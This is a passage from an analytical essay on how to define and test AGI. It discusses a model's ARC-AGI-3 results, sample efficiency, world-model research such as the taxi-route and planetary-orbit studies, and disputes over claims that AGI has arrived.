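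In the same row of the table, effort was set to none, so the model should have had little private reasoning to keep, yet the newer settings still added more than 60 points. This suggests that the harness matters so much because losing track of earlier moves hurt Astra more than losing its reasoning did.

Astra still did some thinking at "None", since a model also computes internally as it produces each word. Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cites a measurement by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Astra had a time horizon of about 31 minutes on tasks done without written reasoning, compared with under four minutes for Sol. Looping might help to explain the difference, as might a larger model or better training.

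In December 2025, before any of these models existed, Chollet told a workshop that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization" (*Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, 2025). The ARC-AGI-3 results don't test this directly, because all the models in the table had further training after pretraining. The scores rose in the same months that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models was falling unusually fast, which suggests that better pretraining may have helped, but RL and memory management were improving too. A direct test would run models of several sizes on the private games after pretraining alone.

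These results support the all-compute claim better than the early grid puzzles did. Reasoning models trained with RL already existed in March 2026. If Astra is mostly a bigger version of those models, then early-2026 methods plus more compute were enough for these games, but not if the looped architecture was essential. As with the other benchmarks, the results clearly support only the compute-plus-algorithms claim.

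### Whether developers trained for the games

A less flattering explanation for the rise is that companies trained their models on large numbers of similar games. In February, Chollet wrote that scores would rise quickly if the big labs targeted the benchmark directly, as he believes they did with ARC-AGI-2. When asked at launch how long the benchmark would last, he answered "in about a year, though it depends on how much it gets explicitly targeted".

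ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months, while Chollet had forecast about a year. In a post that a commenter reproduces in intenex's thread, Chollet wrote that the progress Astra represents had come "about 2x faster than I anticipated", and that the speed of progress would surprise many people. A commenter replied that the difference between six months and a year isn't much of a miss, which is fair because "about a year" was never precise. More importantly, Chollet's forecast depended on how much companies targeted the test, so the early date could mean that general ability grew faster than he expected or that companies practised on the test more than he expected.

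Nobody has produced evidence of targeted training for ARC-AGI-3 comparable to the colour code that revealed Gemini 3's training for the earlier puzzles. OpenAI says its two settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but that statement is about the harness, not the training data.

Some evidence suggests a more general improvement. Latent Space cites a run in which Astra became champion in a Pokémon game in 18 hours, compared with nearly 97 for Sol. Practice on small grid games is unlikely to explain that difference. But the internet has many Pokémon guides, so the result isn't evidence about learning an unfamiliar game.

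The private games in ARC-AGI-3 mostly have different rules from the public ones, and the developers rejected games that were too similar to one another. A model that had practised on a million invented games would still have to work out the rules of each private game. However, that practice might have made it very good at working out small grid games without making it better at learning anything else. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore better evidence of efficient learning than a high score on ARC-AGI-2, but it could still be partly due to preparation.

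### What a count of moves leaves out

*ARC-AGI-3* lists several resources that a learner can use up, including data, time, computation and risk, and uses the number of moves as a single measure of them all. This is reasonable for a person, because more moves usually take more time and expose the player to more of the game. But a model can do an enormous amount of computation between moves, so the number of moves doesn't show how much computation it used.

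Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it. If people finished 42% of their attempts, as on the public games, it paid about $35 per finished game. Astra outplayed these people, but at around ten times the cost. The higher cost counts against Astra under Mitchell's stricter view of efficiency, but not under Chollet's formula.

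The move count also starts at zero for every player, whatever they learned beforehand. In Chollet's terms, moves measure part of a system's experience and none of its prior knowledge. The result shows that Astra, given everything it already knew, needed less experience of each new game than people did. This is a remarkable finding about how Astra learns from its current state, but it doesn't show that Astra could have reached that state on as little data as a person needs.

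### From games to any skill

ARC Prize calls Astra a step change in what leading models can do and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but adds that it is "not claiming that it is AGI". It had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. TNW reports that Mike Knoop, who co-founded the organisation with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Some people at OpenAI, however, announced that AGI had arrived.

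The main reason for caution is that the games are, as ARC Prize itself points out, closed and deterministic. Each has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. This makes it much easier to learn from very little experience. A player of cd82 needs to dip the container in paint only once to learn what dipping does. A new manager who is blunt with one employee learns little about how the next one will react, or even how the same one will react on a bad day. The manager may need dozens of conversations to learn as much as the player learns from a single key press, and clever reasoning between conversations can't replace all of them.

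ARC Prize's definition also covers *any* skill a person can learn, while all 135 games share one screen format, a handful of controls and a clear signal when the player completes a level. The linking premise holds only if efficiency in these games indicates efficiency at skills such as nursing, sailing or running a restaurant kitchen, where effects are uncertain and success is partly a matter of opinion. Chollet has announced ARC-AGI-4 for the first quarter of 2027, and ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation. A test of the definition as written would also need tasks in which repeating an action can produce a different result and the learner gets no signal when it succeeds.

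## AGI as building a model of the world from little data

GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, but ARC Prize scored it only on how efficiently it won them. A player who understands a game can also say which squares nobody can reach, or set up a position that earns no points. Some researchers think this wider understanding makes an intelligence general. On their definition, an AGI can build a predictive model of its environment from few observations and use it for goals it wasn't trained on.

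In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) define a world model as an agent's internal representation of an environment, including its rules, objects and causal relations. They regard the ability to infer and revise such a model through interaction, which they call world model induction, as a critical component of AGI. Other researchers use "world model" more loosely, and according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), it can also refer to video generators and learned simulators. The same paper notes that a world model needn't capture everything. A driver's model of a car can leave out the chemistry of petrol as long as it predicts what the pedals do.

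### A route and a map

Suppose two guests arrive at a large hotel. One memorises the route to breakfast after a single walk: left, left, down the stairs, right. She has learned the task from one example and wastes no steps. The other guest takes longer on the first morning because he tries a side corridor. When the hotel later closes the stairs, the first guest is lost. The second knows another way down, and could also point towards his room from the breakfast table.

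A test that counts steps to breakfast ranks the first guest higher. She learned the skill faster, but she can't answer a new question about the same building.

Ying and colleagues explain how a few observations can be enough to build a model. People hold models at several levels of generality, from a mental map of New York to an understanding of how physical objects behave. The general models narrow down what a specific one could look like. If a new device could work in 1,000 equally likely ways, finding the right one takes about ten yes-or-no observations, each ruling out half of the remaining possibilities. If experience with other devices has already ruled out all but eight, three observations are enough.

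### When the counting starts

In that example, earlier experience with other devices saved the seven observations. Anyone who claims that a system learns from little data therefore has to say when they start counting the data.

If we count data only from when a trained system meets a new task, Astra already does well, since it usually needed fewer moves than people did on ARC-AGI-3. If we also count training, AI systems can need far more data than people. DeepMind's AlphaStar first imitated human games, then played the equivalent of 60,000 years of StarCraft II against itself. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* compares this with a 35-year-old professional player who is assumed to have practised for all 16 waking hours of every day since birth, or about 23 years in total. AlphaStar still used over 2,500 times as much experience.

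The two kinds of sample efficiency can move in opposite directions. Doubling a model's pretraining data may help it learn new tasks from fewer examples but may also worsen its lifetime efficiency.

Someone who wants to use a finished system will mostly care about its efficiency on new tasks. Lifetime efficiency matters more where large amounts of data don't exist. The same essay gives the example of psychotherapy, where few sessions are recorded because they are private. A few sessions might be enough if what a model learns from novels and medical textbooks carries over to therapy, but if it doesn't, training on more novels won't help.

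### A child's words and a model's tokens

The amount of data that people and models learn from is easiest to compare for language. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), children can acquire a language from fewer than 100 million words. Large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many, and still do worse than people on many tests. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is roughly a trillion words, or 10,000 times the child's 100 million.

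That ratio overstates the difference, because a language model also learns law, chemistry and several foreign languages. In *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), an invented dialogue between a believer in scaling and a sceptic, the believer adds that much of the training text is irrelevant e-commerce junk.

The believer's other reply is that evolution trained the child's brain for hundreds of millions of years, on far more data than any model has seen. But very little of that data can have reached the child. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, which is 750 megabytes, and it has to specify the rest of the body as well as the brain. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. The genome can't contain English either, since a baby learns whichever language it hears.

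Evolution can pass on a good way of learning and general assumptions such as Chollet's core knowledge. A supporter of scaling can answer that pretraining does the same for a model, so only data after pretraining should count. This argument is hard to accept for vocabulary, which a child has to learn rather than inherit.

Another reply is that the senses supply the missing data. LeCun has estimated in talks that between 10^14 and 10^15 bytes of visual information reach a child's brain by age four. Chinchilla's training text comes to about 6 × 10^12 bytes, so by this estimate the child uses more data. LeCun takes this as a reason to train machines on more than text.

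However, most of those bytes are redundant, because one moment looks much like the next. Children born blind also learn to talk without them. The 2024 BabyLM challenge included a track for models that learn from both images and text, but only three teams entered it, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that none of their eight models beat the baselines. That is too few entries to show that pictures are useless, but the results give no sign that sight explains the gap in language learning. Sight probably matters much more for learning how objects behave.

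### Whether larger models need less data

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) reported that larger models reach a given loss after processing less text. If this continued far enough, scaling alone would close the gap with children.

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how much data a larger model could save. If both exponents in the formula are one third, a model of the best size for its compute budget has equal penalties for finite size and finite data. An infinitely large model would have no size penalty, so it could reach the same loss with twice the data penalty. It would then need only one eighth of the data, because the data penalty is inversely proportional to the cube root of the amount of data.

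Under these assumptions, unlimited model size reduces the data needed by less than one order of magnitude, while the gap with children is three or four. The calculation extends the formula far beyond the models Hoffmann and colleagues trained, and it assumes a model sees each text only once. It gives a rough limit on how much data larger models can save with the same method, and better methods could save more.

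Scaling has done more to improve learning after training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, compared eight models with up to 175 billion parameters. On many tasks, a few worked examples in the prompt helped the larger models more. The larger models were better at learning from little data within a session, although each had needed a huge amount of training data.

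Patel's sceptic points out that a child who learns that the Earth goes round the sun immediately sees the night sky differently, while a model must still be trained on an idea many times, in many contexts, before it uses it reliably. A model can apply a fact from its prompt straight away, but only within that session.

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, tests lifetime efficiency directly by limiting the amount of data. The limit is 100 million words (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes a stricter track with fewer than 10 million words.

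The results are better than the ratio of 10,000 would suggest. On the first contest's own tests, the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found that models from the 2024 contest had learned a wide range of grammatical constructions, including hard ones. In that contest, entries that used more training compute also tended to score higher. Extra compute and better methods can apparently make up for some of the missing data, which supports the compute-plus-algorithms claim.

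But the contest mostly tests grammar and reading comprehension. A model can learn that "the keys is on the table" is wrong without learning that keys slide off a table when someone tips it. These results are therefore good evidence that machines can learn a language from about as many words as a child encounters, but weak evidence that they can learn how the world works from the same amount of text.

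### Good directions from a bad map

Supporters of scaling argue that models trained on text should still learn how the world works. Patel's believer says that predicting the next paragraph of *The Selfish Gene* requires understanding the gene-centred view of evolution. If accurate prediction requires a model of the world, training for accurate prediction should produce one.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this on the streets of Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, generated millions of routes on a map with 4,580 intersections, and trained transformers to predict the next turn. One model, trained only on shortest routes, chose a legal turn almost every time. For start and end points that were never paired in its training data, it found the shortest route in 97% of cases.

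Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the model had a coherent map. If two different routes lead to the same intersection, and the destination is the same, then the same continuations are legal after both. The model scored only 0.10 out of 1 for recognising this. In a further test, they sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a different legal one, like a driver who meets a road closure. The table shows how often the models still produced a valid route when these forced turns were random:

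| Routes in training | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with varying traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The model trained on shortest routes resembles the hotel guest who memorised the way to breakfast, except that it learned slowly, from 120 million tokens of directions.

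The random-walk model was far more robust. It had the same number of parameters as the model trained with varying traffic, 1.5 billion, so size doesn't explain the difference. It had more data, 4.7 billion tokens against 1.7 billion, but the variety of that data was probably more important. Random walks include streets that drivers would normally avoid, and a driver needs to know those streets when the usual one is closed. Even this model scored only 0.50 on the intersection test. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by its directions, some streets ran in impossible directions and crossed over others.

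They use a game to explain how a model can predict so well despite having learned so little. The game is Connect 4 on a board with seven columns, each 1,000 disks high, where play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random without checking the board will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models on puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but scored only 0.21 for recognising when two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements. Larger models didn't consistently score higher. Llama 3 scored 0.18 with 8 billion parameters and 0.25 with 70 billion, a difference barely larger than the margin of error, and GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5. All these models are from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

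### Kepler without Newton

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. His law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover, such as predicting the path of a cannonball.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer would go from predicting orbits, as Kepler did, to learning the Newtonian mechanics that explains them. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, or 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for solar systems it hadn't seen were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

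They then gave the model a small amount of extra training to predict the force on each planet. A model that had already learned Newton's law should have learned this easily. Instead, this model's predictions implied a different nonsensical law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems. For one sample, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a planet's mass. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

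The failure depended heavily on how the researchers had set the model up. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, noticed that the model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate that token 3,001 is next to token 3,002. They gave their own transformers ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that the models learned to recover from small errors. These models worked out the shapes of the ellipses almost perfectly, but represented the force less precisely. When they limited a model to the two most recent positions, it represented the force with an R² of about 0.999.

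So transformers can learn Newton's law in this setting. But Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs exactly two. A scientist studying an unknown law wouldn't have that hint. The model given 100 positions also predicted better than the one that learned the force, because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Training that rewards only prediction can therefore favour fitting an ellipse, as Kepler did, over learning Newton's force law.

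More scale didn't help much either. In a simplified version with one moving point, Liu and colleagues kept the 7,000 tokens and increased the data to 100 million tokens. The improvements shrank as the data grew, and making the model's representation of each token 24 times larger helped little. Cutting the number of possible positions to 128 helped a lot. These results come from small networks in a toy world, so they don't rule out that much larger models, trained on far more varied data, learn deeper laws. But they show that very accurate prediction doesn't establish that a model has learned the underlying law.

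### Asking new questions about the same world

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents WorldTest, a method that would distinguish the two hotel guests. A person or model first explores an unfamiliar environment with no goal or reward, for as long as it likes, and can reset the environment to its starting state. It must then answer a question that requires understanding how the environment works.

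Their benchmark, AutumnBench, applies this to 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and sandcastles. In 17 of them, the same action can have different results, unlike in ARC-AGI-3. There are three tasks for each world, which makes 129 in total:

- Prediction: the learner sees a sequence with parts hidden, and picks the correct final picture from six.
- Change detection: one of the rules changes partway through, and the learner has to notice when.
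- Planning: the learner has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People outperformed the models on every task type and in every environment.

The human score is much higher than a typical participant's, though. For each problem, Warrier and colleagues used the 80th percentile of 20 people's scores, because they judged that many online participants hadn't tried very hard. On a planning problem that only two people in five could solve, the 80th-percentile score would almost always be full marks. Each model had a single attempt. The models did worse than a very good human standard, but the result doesn't show how they compare with a typical person.

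How the models explored is more revealing. Resetting the world and waiting to see what happens each made up about 12.5% of the different actions people tried, but together they made up less than 7% for every model. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset the world in 31 of the 43 environments. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as a scientist reruns an experiment with one thing changed. The models did this far less. They also often kept using their rules even when they noticed during a test that the rules were wrong.

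Warrier and colleagues also ranked the models by cost per problem. Scores rose steadily with cost in 25 environments but not in the other 18. The researchers suggest that scaling won't fix some of the models' limitations. This goes beyond the evidence, because the five models come from four companies and differ in training and price as well as in computation. Running one model at several levels of effort would be a better test. The models are also more than a year old and predate Astra.

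Developers also get to know any fixed set of worlds, so Ying and colleagues, who include Chollet, propose a process that keeps generating new games. Each game should have unfamiliar rules that players must discover, but be easy for average people to pick up. Together, the games should require many kinds of model, including models of what other players want and believe. Researchers could then count how many attempts a system needs to reach average human performance. The quick saturation of ARC-AGI-3 suggests that Ying and colleagues are right to want a continuous supply of new games.

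### Why a competent agent must have a model

All these tests check whether a system has a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have one, however its developers trained it.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a stiff lever opens a door 70% of the time. We give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways: press a red button and then get at most 60 successes in 100 tries of the lever, or press a blue button and then get more than 60. A competent agent presses blue, because more than 60 successes is much more likely. We repeat the choice with 61, 62 and so on, and the agent switches to red at around 70. We can therefore estimate how often the lever works from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent. Doing this for every action in every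 situation recovers a model of the whole environment.

The error in each recovered probability is at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

- P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular result.
- n is the largest number of steps, or subgoals, in the goals that the agent can handle.
- δ measures how far the agent falls short. It succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would.

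With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 when n is 101 and 0.0075 when n is 10,001. Agents that can pursue longer goals must have more accurate models. An agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a model.

The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, fixed rules and a way to get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and does not act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions, though an agent that acts at random must be more competent for its model to be recovered. Real environments still break the others, because laws change and some mistakes can't be undone. In a small simulation, Richens and colleagues could recover a good model even from agents that failed completely at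 some goals.

The taxi results are consistent with the theorem. The model trained on shortest routes was excellent at one kind of goal but failed when the route changed, so it lacked the broad competence that the theorem requires. It also lacked a coherent map.

The theorem gives only limited support to either side of the argument about scaling. It implies that if scaling produces an agent that is competent at many long goals, that agent will have a world model, even if nobody designed one into it. But it doesn't show that scaling will produce such an agent. It also places no limit on how much data the agent used, so it doesn't address the definition's requirement that the model come from little data. Block's lookup table, which lists the best action for every history and every goal, would contain an accurate world model in the theorem's sense.

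### Whether new methods are needed

LeCun, Sutton and Marcus all think that AGI needs something other than larger language models, but they disagree about what.

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed a different architecture, with a separate world model that the system would use to compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. The world model would predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel, because some details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, can't be predicted and don't matter for a task like driving.

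In a 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton argued that language models learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. He wants agents with goals of their own that act, see the results and keep learning from them. Supporters of scaling often quote his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods that use more and more computation beat methods built on human knowledge. Sutton considers his criticism consistent with the essay, because language models get their knowledge from text that people wrote.

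Marcus has long argued for combining neural networks with explicit symbols that the system can look up and correct, such as a record of which objects exist and where they are. Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games look a lot like such a record. They can count as evidence for his view, because they are symbolic models of the kind he asked for, or against it, because Astra devised the notation itself.

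The opposing view is that prediction at sufficient scale produces world models without special machinery. Patel's believer cites the finding that training language models on computer code improves their reasoning in ordinary language, which suggests that they learn more than surface patterns in the text. He also cites a transformer trained only on lists of Othello moves, with no description of the board. Researchers could read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity.

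The Othello result is weaker than it looks. Vafa and colleagues tested two such networks in 2024. The one trained on randomly generated games recognised when different openings led to the same position, but the one trained on championship games mostly didn't. As with the taxi routes, varied data mattered a lot. So supporters of scaling can reasonably reply to the failures in small worlds that internet text is far more varied than a set of shortest routes.

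Patel's sceptic has a deeper objection. Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and knowing the theory afterwards didn't make him more intelligent. In the same way, a good world model inside a network may show only that the training process is good at finding such models, but the definition requires the system itself to build new ones. Astra's performance on unfamiliar games is the best answer so far, because Astra worked out the rules during play, after training had ended.

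If current models matched typical people on new, private AutumnBench worlds, including the random ones, LeCun and Marcus would have much less reason to think that building a world model from a few observations requires a new architecture. That result might not persuade Sutton unless the models also kept what they had learned.

Supporters of scaling should become less confident if much larger transformers, trained on the same shortest routes through Manhattan, still couldn't handle detours. But they could blame the narrow data, so a fairer test would vary model size and route variety separately.

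The most informative test of lifetime efficiency would train several systems on what a young child sees and hears, then ask them what will happen when someone tips the table. If larger versions of today's models steadily approached a four-year-old's answers, the critics would have to concede part of their argument. If those models levelled off while a system like LeCun's kept improving on the same data, the case for a new method would be very strong.

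## Changing the definition after the results are in

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he thought AGI had arrived: "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*). He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, but he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

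Neither man named a test that Astra had passed. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) says Brockman was using OpenAI's description of AGI as systems generally smarter than humans. That description differs from the wording in OpenAI's charter and doesn't specify what the systems have to be smarter at.

Brockman was vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he called AGI "this blurry thing". He said that people at OpenAI had once expected a moment everyone would recognise, but it never came. He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". A survey could check that prediction, but the result would depend on people's thresholds as much as on the model.

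Huang had a financial interest in the claim. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and his post also announced that OpenAI would soon be running 400,000 more Nvidia chips. This is a good reason to want evidence from someone else, though it doesn't make the claim false.

### Comparing Astra with older tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a scholarly association with its own journal and conference, looked for that evidence. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. They include Turing's imitation game, the Coffee Test (make coffee in a stranger's kitchen), the Robot Student Test (earn a degree) and Nils Nilsson's Employment Test (do the jobs people are paid to do).

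The society found strong results in some areas. By OpenAI's figures, Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can use ordinary software. But nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers can't explain.

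The society also warned against crediting Astra with what other systems had done. OpenAI announced its proof on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of the AGI claims, but a more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had only formalised and verified it.

These older tests have the advantage that their designers couldn't have tailored them to Astra, but anyone who cites them now still chooses among them after seeing the results. Suppose there are ten proposed tests, and a system that isn't AGI has a 20% chance of passing each one. If the tests were independent, the chance that it passes at least one would be 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, so a company would nearly always have a success to announce. A sceptic could likewise pick out a failure, since a system that is AGI and has a 90% chance of passing each test would still fail at least one of the ten 65% of the time. Real tests overlap,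 which shrinks both figures, but one favourable result is still weak evidence for either side.

### Revision and evasion

Changing a test after seeing the results is sometimes right. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language. Once investigators suspected this, they sensibly had someone who didn't know the answer ask the question. This made the test harder after the horse had passed it, but it was still a test of arithmetic.

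This is legitimate revision. The property stays fixed, and the test changes because somebody has shown that it measures the property badly. Changing the property to protect a conclusion is evasion. If Hans had answered correctly even when questioned by strangers who didn't know the answers, and the investigators had then announced that real arithmetic includes long division, they would have been evading the result.

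In the argument about scaling, revision replaces the measure M or the pass mark T, while evasion replaces D, the property that the definition names. People may have honest reasons to change D. For example, a regulator who used to care about breadth may decide that autonomy matters more. The regulator should then say so, and should admit it if the system has met the old standard.

A critic's motives are hard to see, so it helps to ask whether the critic can explain how a system passed the test without having the property. With Hans, the explanation was body language. It also helps to ask whether the critic would have raised the same fault if the system had failed.

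### Raising the bar

Musser (2026) writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the field used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after every advance, such as the victories at chess and Go, to keep the two apart. If that was the motive, the revisions were evasive, but there was also a good reason to revise the definition after chess. Deep Blue won using methods that were useless for almost anything else, which showed that a machine could play superb chess without general intelligence.

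Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks people have since raised the standard for AGI in another way. He told Musser that many now use "AGI" for what he would call superintelligence, which confuses generality with performance. For example, Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less and would learn much better. A machine that learned only as well as Bach does would fail that test, so the standard is a poor definition of human-level AGI. It would be evasion only if Bach used to ask for less.

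ARC Prize makes its tests harder as a matter of policy. "As frontier AI capabilities advance, our benchmarks must advance with them," it wrote when it published Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. Its definition of AGI, based on efficient learning, has not changed with the tests, and each test is supposed to measure the gap that remains. The organisation can also explain how a system might pass without meeting the definition, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. It had already said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

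This looks like revision, but it is compatible with what the foundation said earlier. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* had reported in the spring that, according to the foundation, the test would give warning of true AGI, and a warning is weaker than proof. If the test was meant as a warning, though, that warning came in September. Chollet had also said that any rapid improvement in scores would mean real progress towards AGI, and ARC Prize did describe Astra's result as progress.

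Anyone who replaces every saturated test also needs a rule for when to stop, because testers who look for something AI can't do will usually find it. Chollet gave one in 2024, when he wrote that AGI will be here once no one can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. That rule works only while ordinary people can pass the tests. ARC Prize is now considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI), but few people could improve an AI system, however long they had to learn. If the next test requires an ability that most people lack, a failing score will no longer show a gap between AI and people, and the foundation will have changed its definition in practice. It can prevent this by trying each test on members of the public, as it did with the games.

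### Marcus's ten tasks

Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). Marcus also published a "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra", whose main points appear in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum thread started by gleem. He accepted that Astra was probably a genuine advance. He expected it to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He wanted to see it try ten tasks that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet done successfully.

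The tasks come from a bet that Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, say that four of the tasks suit ordinary adults, two require an expert and four push the limits of the most proficient people. Taken in the order they list them, the tasks are:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
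| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; understand a new novel; write short biographies without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| Limit of human ability | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries; convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

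Marcus and Brundage have bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000. Using ten unrelated systems doesn't count, although some tailoring to each task is allowed. The two men agree that eight successes would be "strong evidence" for the "general" in AGI.

Marcus also co-signed the 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires a system to match a well-educated adult in ten mental abilities. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, accuses him of helping to write that definition and then shifting the debate to harder tasks. But he agreed on the harder tasks ten months before the definition appeared and 20 months before Astra, so he can't have invented them to avoid admitting that Astra was AGI.

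But the two standards are very different, and Forrester is right that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. A system must succeed on at least two of the last four tasks to reach eight. Nearly every well-educated adult would fall short of that, and so might a machine that matched such an adult in every mental ability.

Marcus can consistently use both standards if he takes the definition to specify what AGI is and the tasks to be one way of showing that it has arrived. Eight successes would then be strong evidence for AGI, while a lower score would be much weaker evidence against it. Similarly, someone who wins an Olympic marathon is certainly fit, but someone who has never run one may be fit too. It would be inconsistent to treat Astra's failure to write an Oscar-quality screenplay as evidence that it falls short of the 2025 definition. A failure to follow the plot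 of an ordinary film would be a fair objection under either standard.

His remark that no AI had succeeded on any task should also be treated with some care, because judges decide that under the terms of the bet. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 come fairly close to the video-game task, though those games are small and all share one format. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is surely a discovery of the required quality, but the task requires "little or no human involvement", and Alpöge guided the work.

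### Lowering the bar

Critics were accusing others of lowering the bar for AGI before Astra. When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived, Marcus and a co-author responded in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* with criteria Marcus had drawn up a year earlier after consulting Goertzel and Legg. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus raised a similar objection in 2026 in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that recent claims that AGI is here confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility, which they say has historically been central to the idea of AGI.

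This is a reasonable argument about which definition is best, but a charge of evasion would need more support, because AGI never had one agreed meaning. Evasion means abandoning a standard you used to hold. Agüera y Arcas has said much the same thing since 2023, so he may be using a poor definition, but he hasn't changed it to fit new results.

Even Legg has been accused of changing the definition. He once described AGI as AI that does better than typical people on virtually all the cognitive tasks people can typically do, and Marcus called this "a subtle redefinition that dramatically moves the goal posts". But "virtually all" is a demanding standard if those tasks include learning a new job. Legg also said only that AGI was "not too far off", not that it had been achieved, though a lower standard would have made his forecast more likely to come true.

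Huang's record is harder to defend. According to Fortune (2026), he had declared AGI twice before. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes one of those declarations, made in March, when the criterion was an AI that could build a billion-dollar company. If AGI already existed in March, it can't have arrived in September in the same sense. Huang gave no second criterion, so nobody can tell whether he had made the first one stricter, loosened it or stopped using it.

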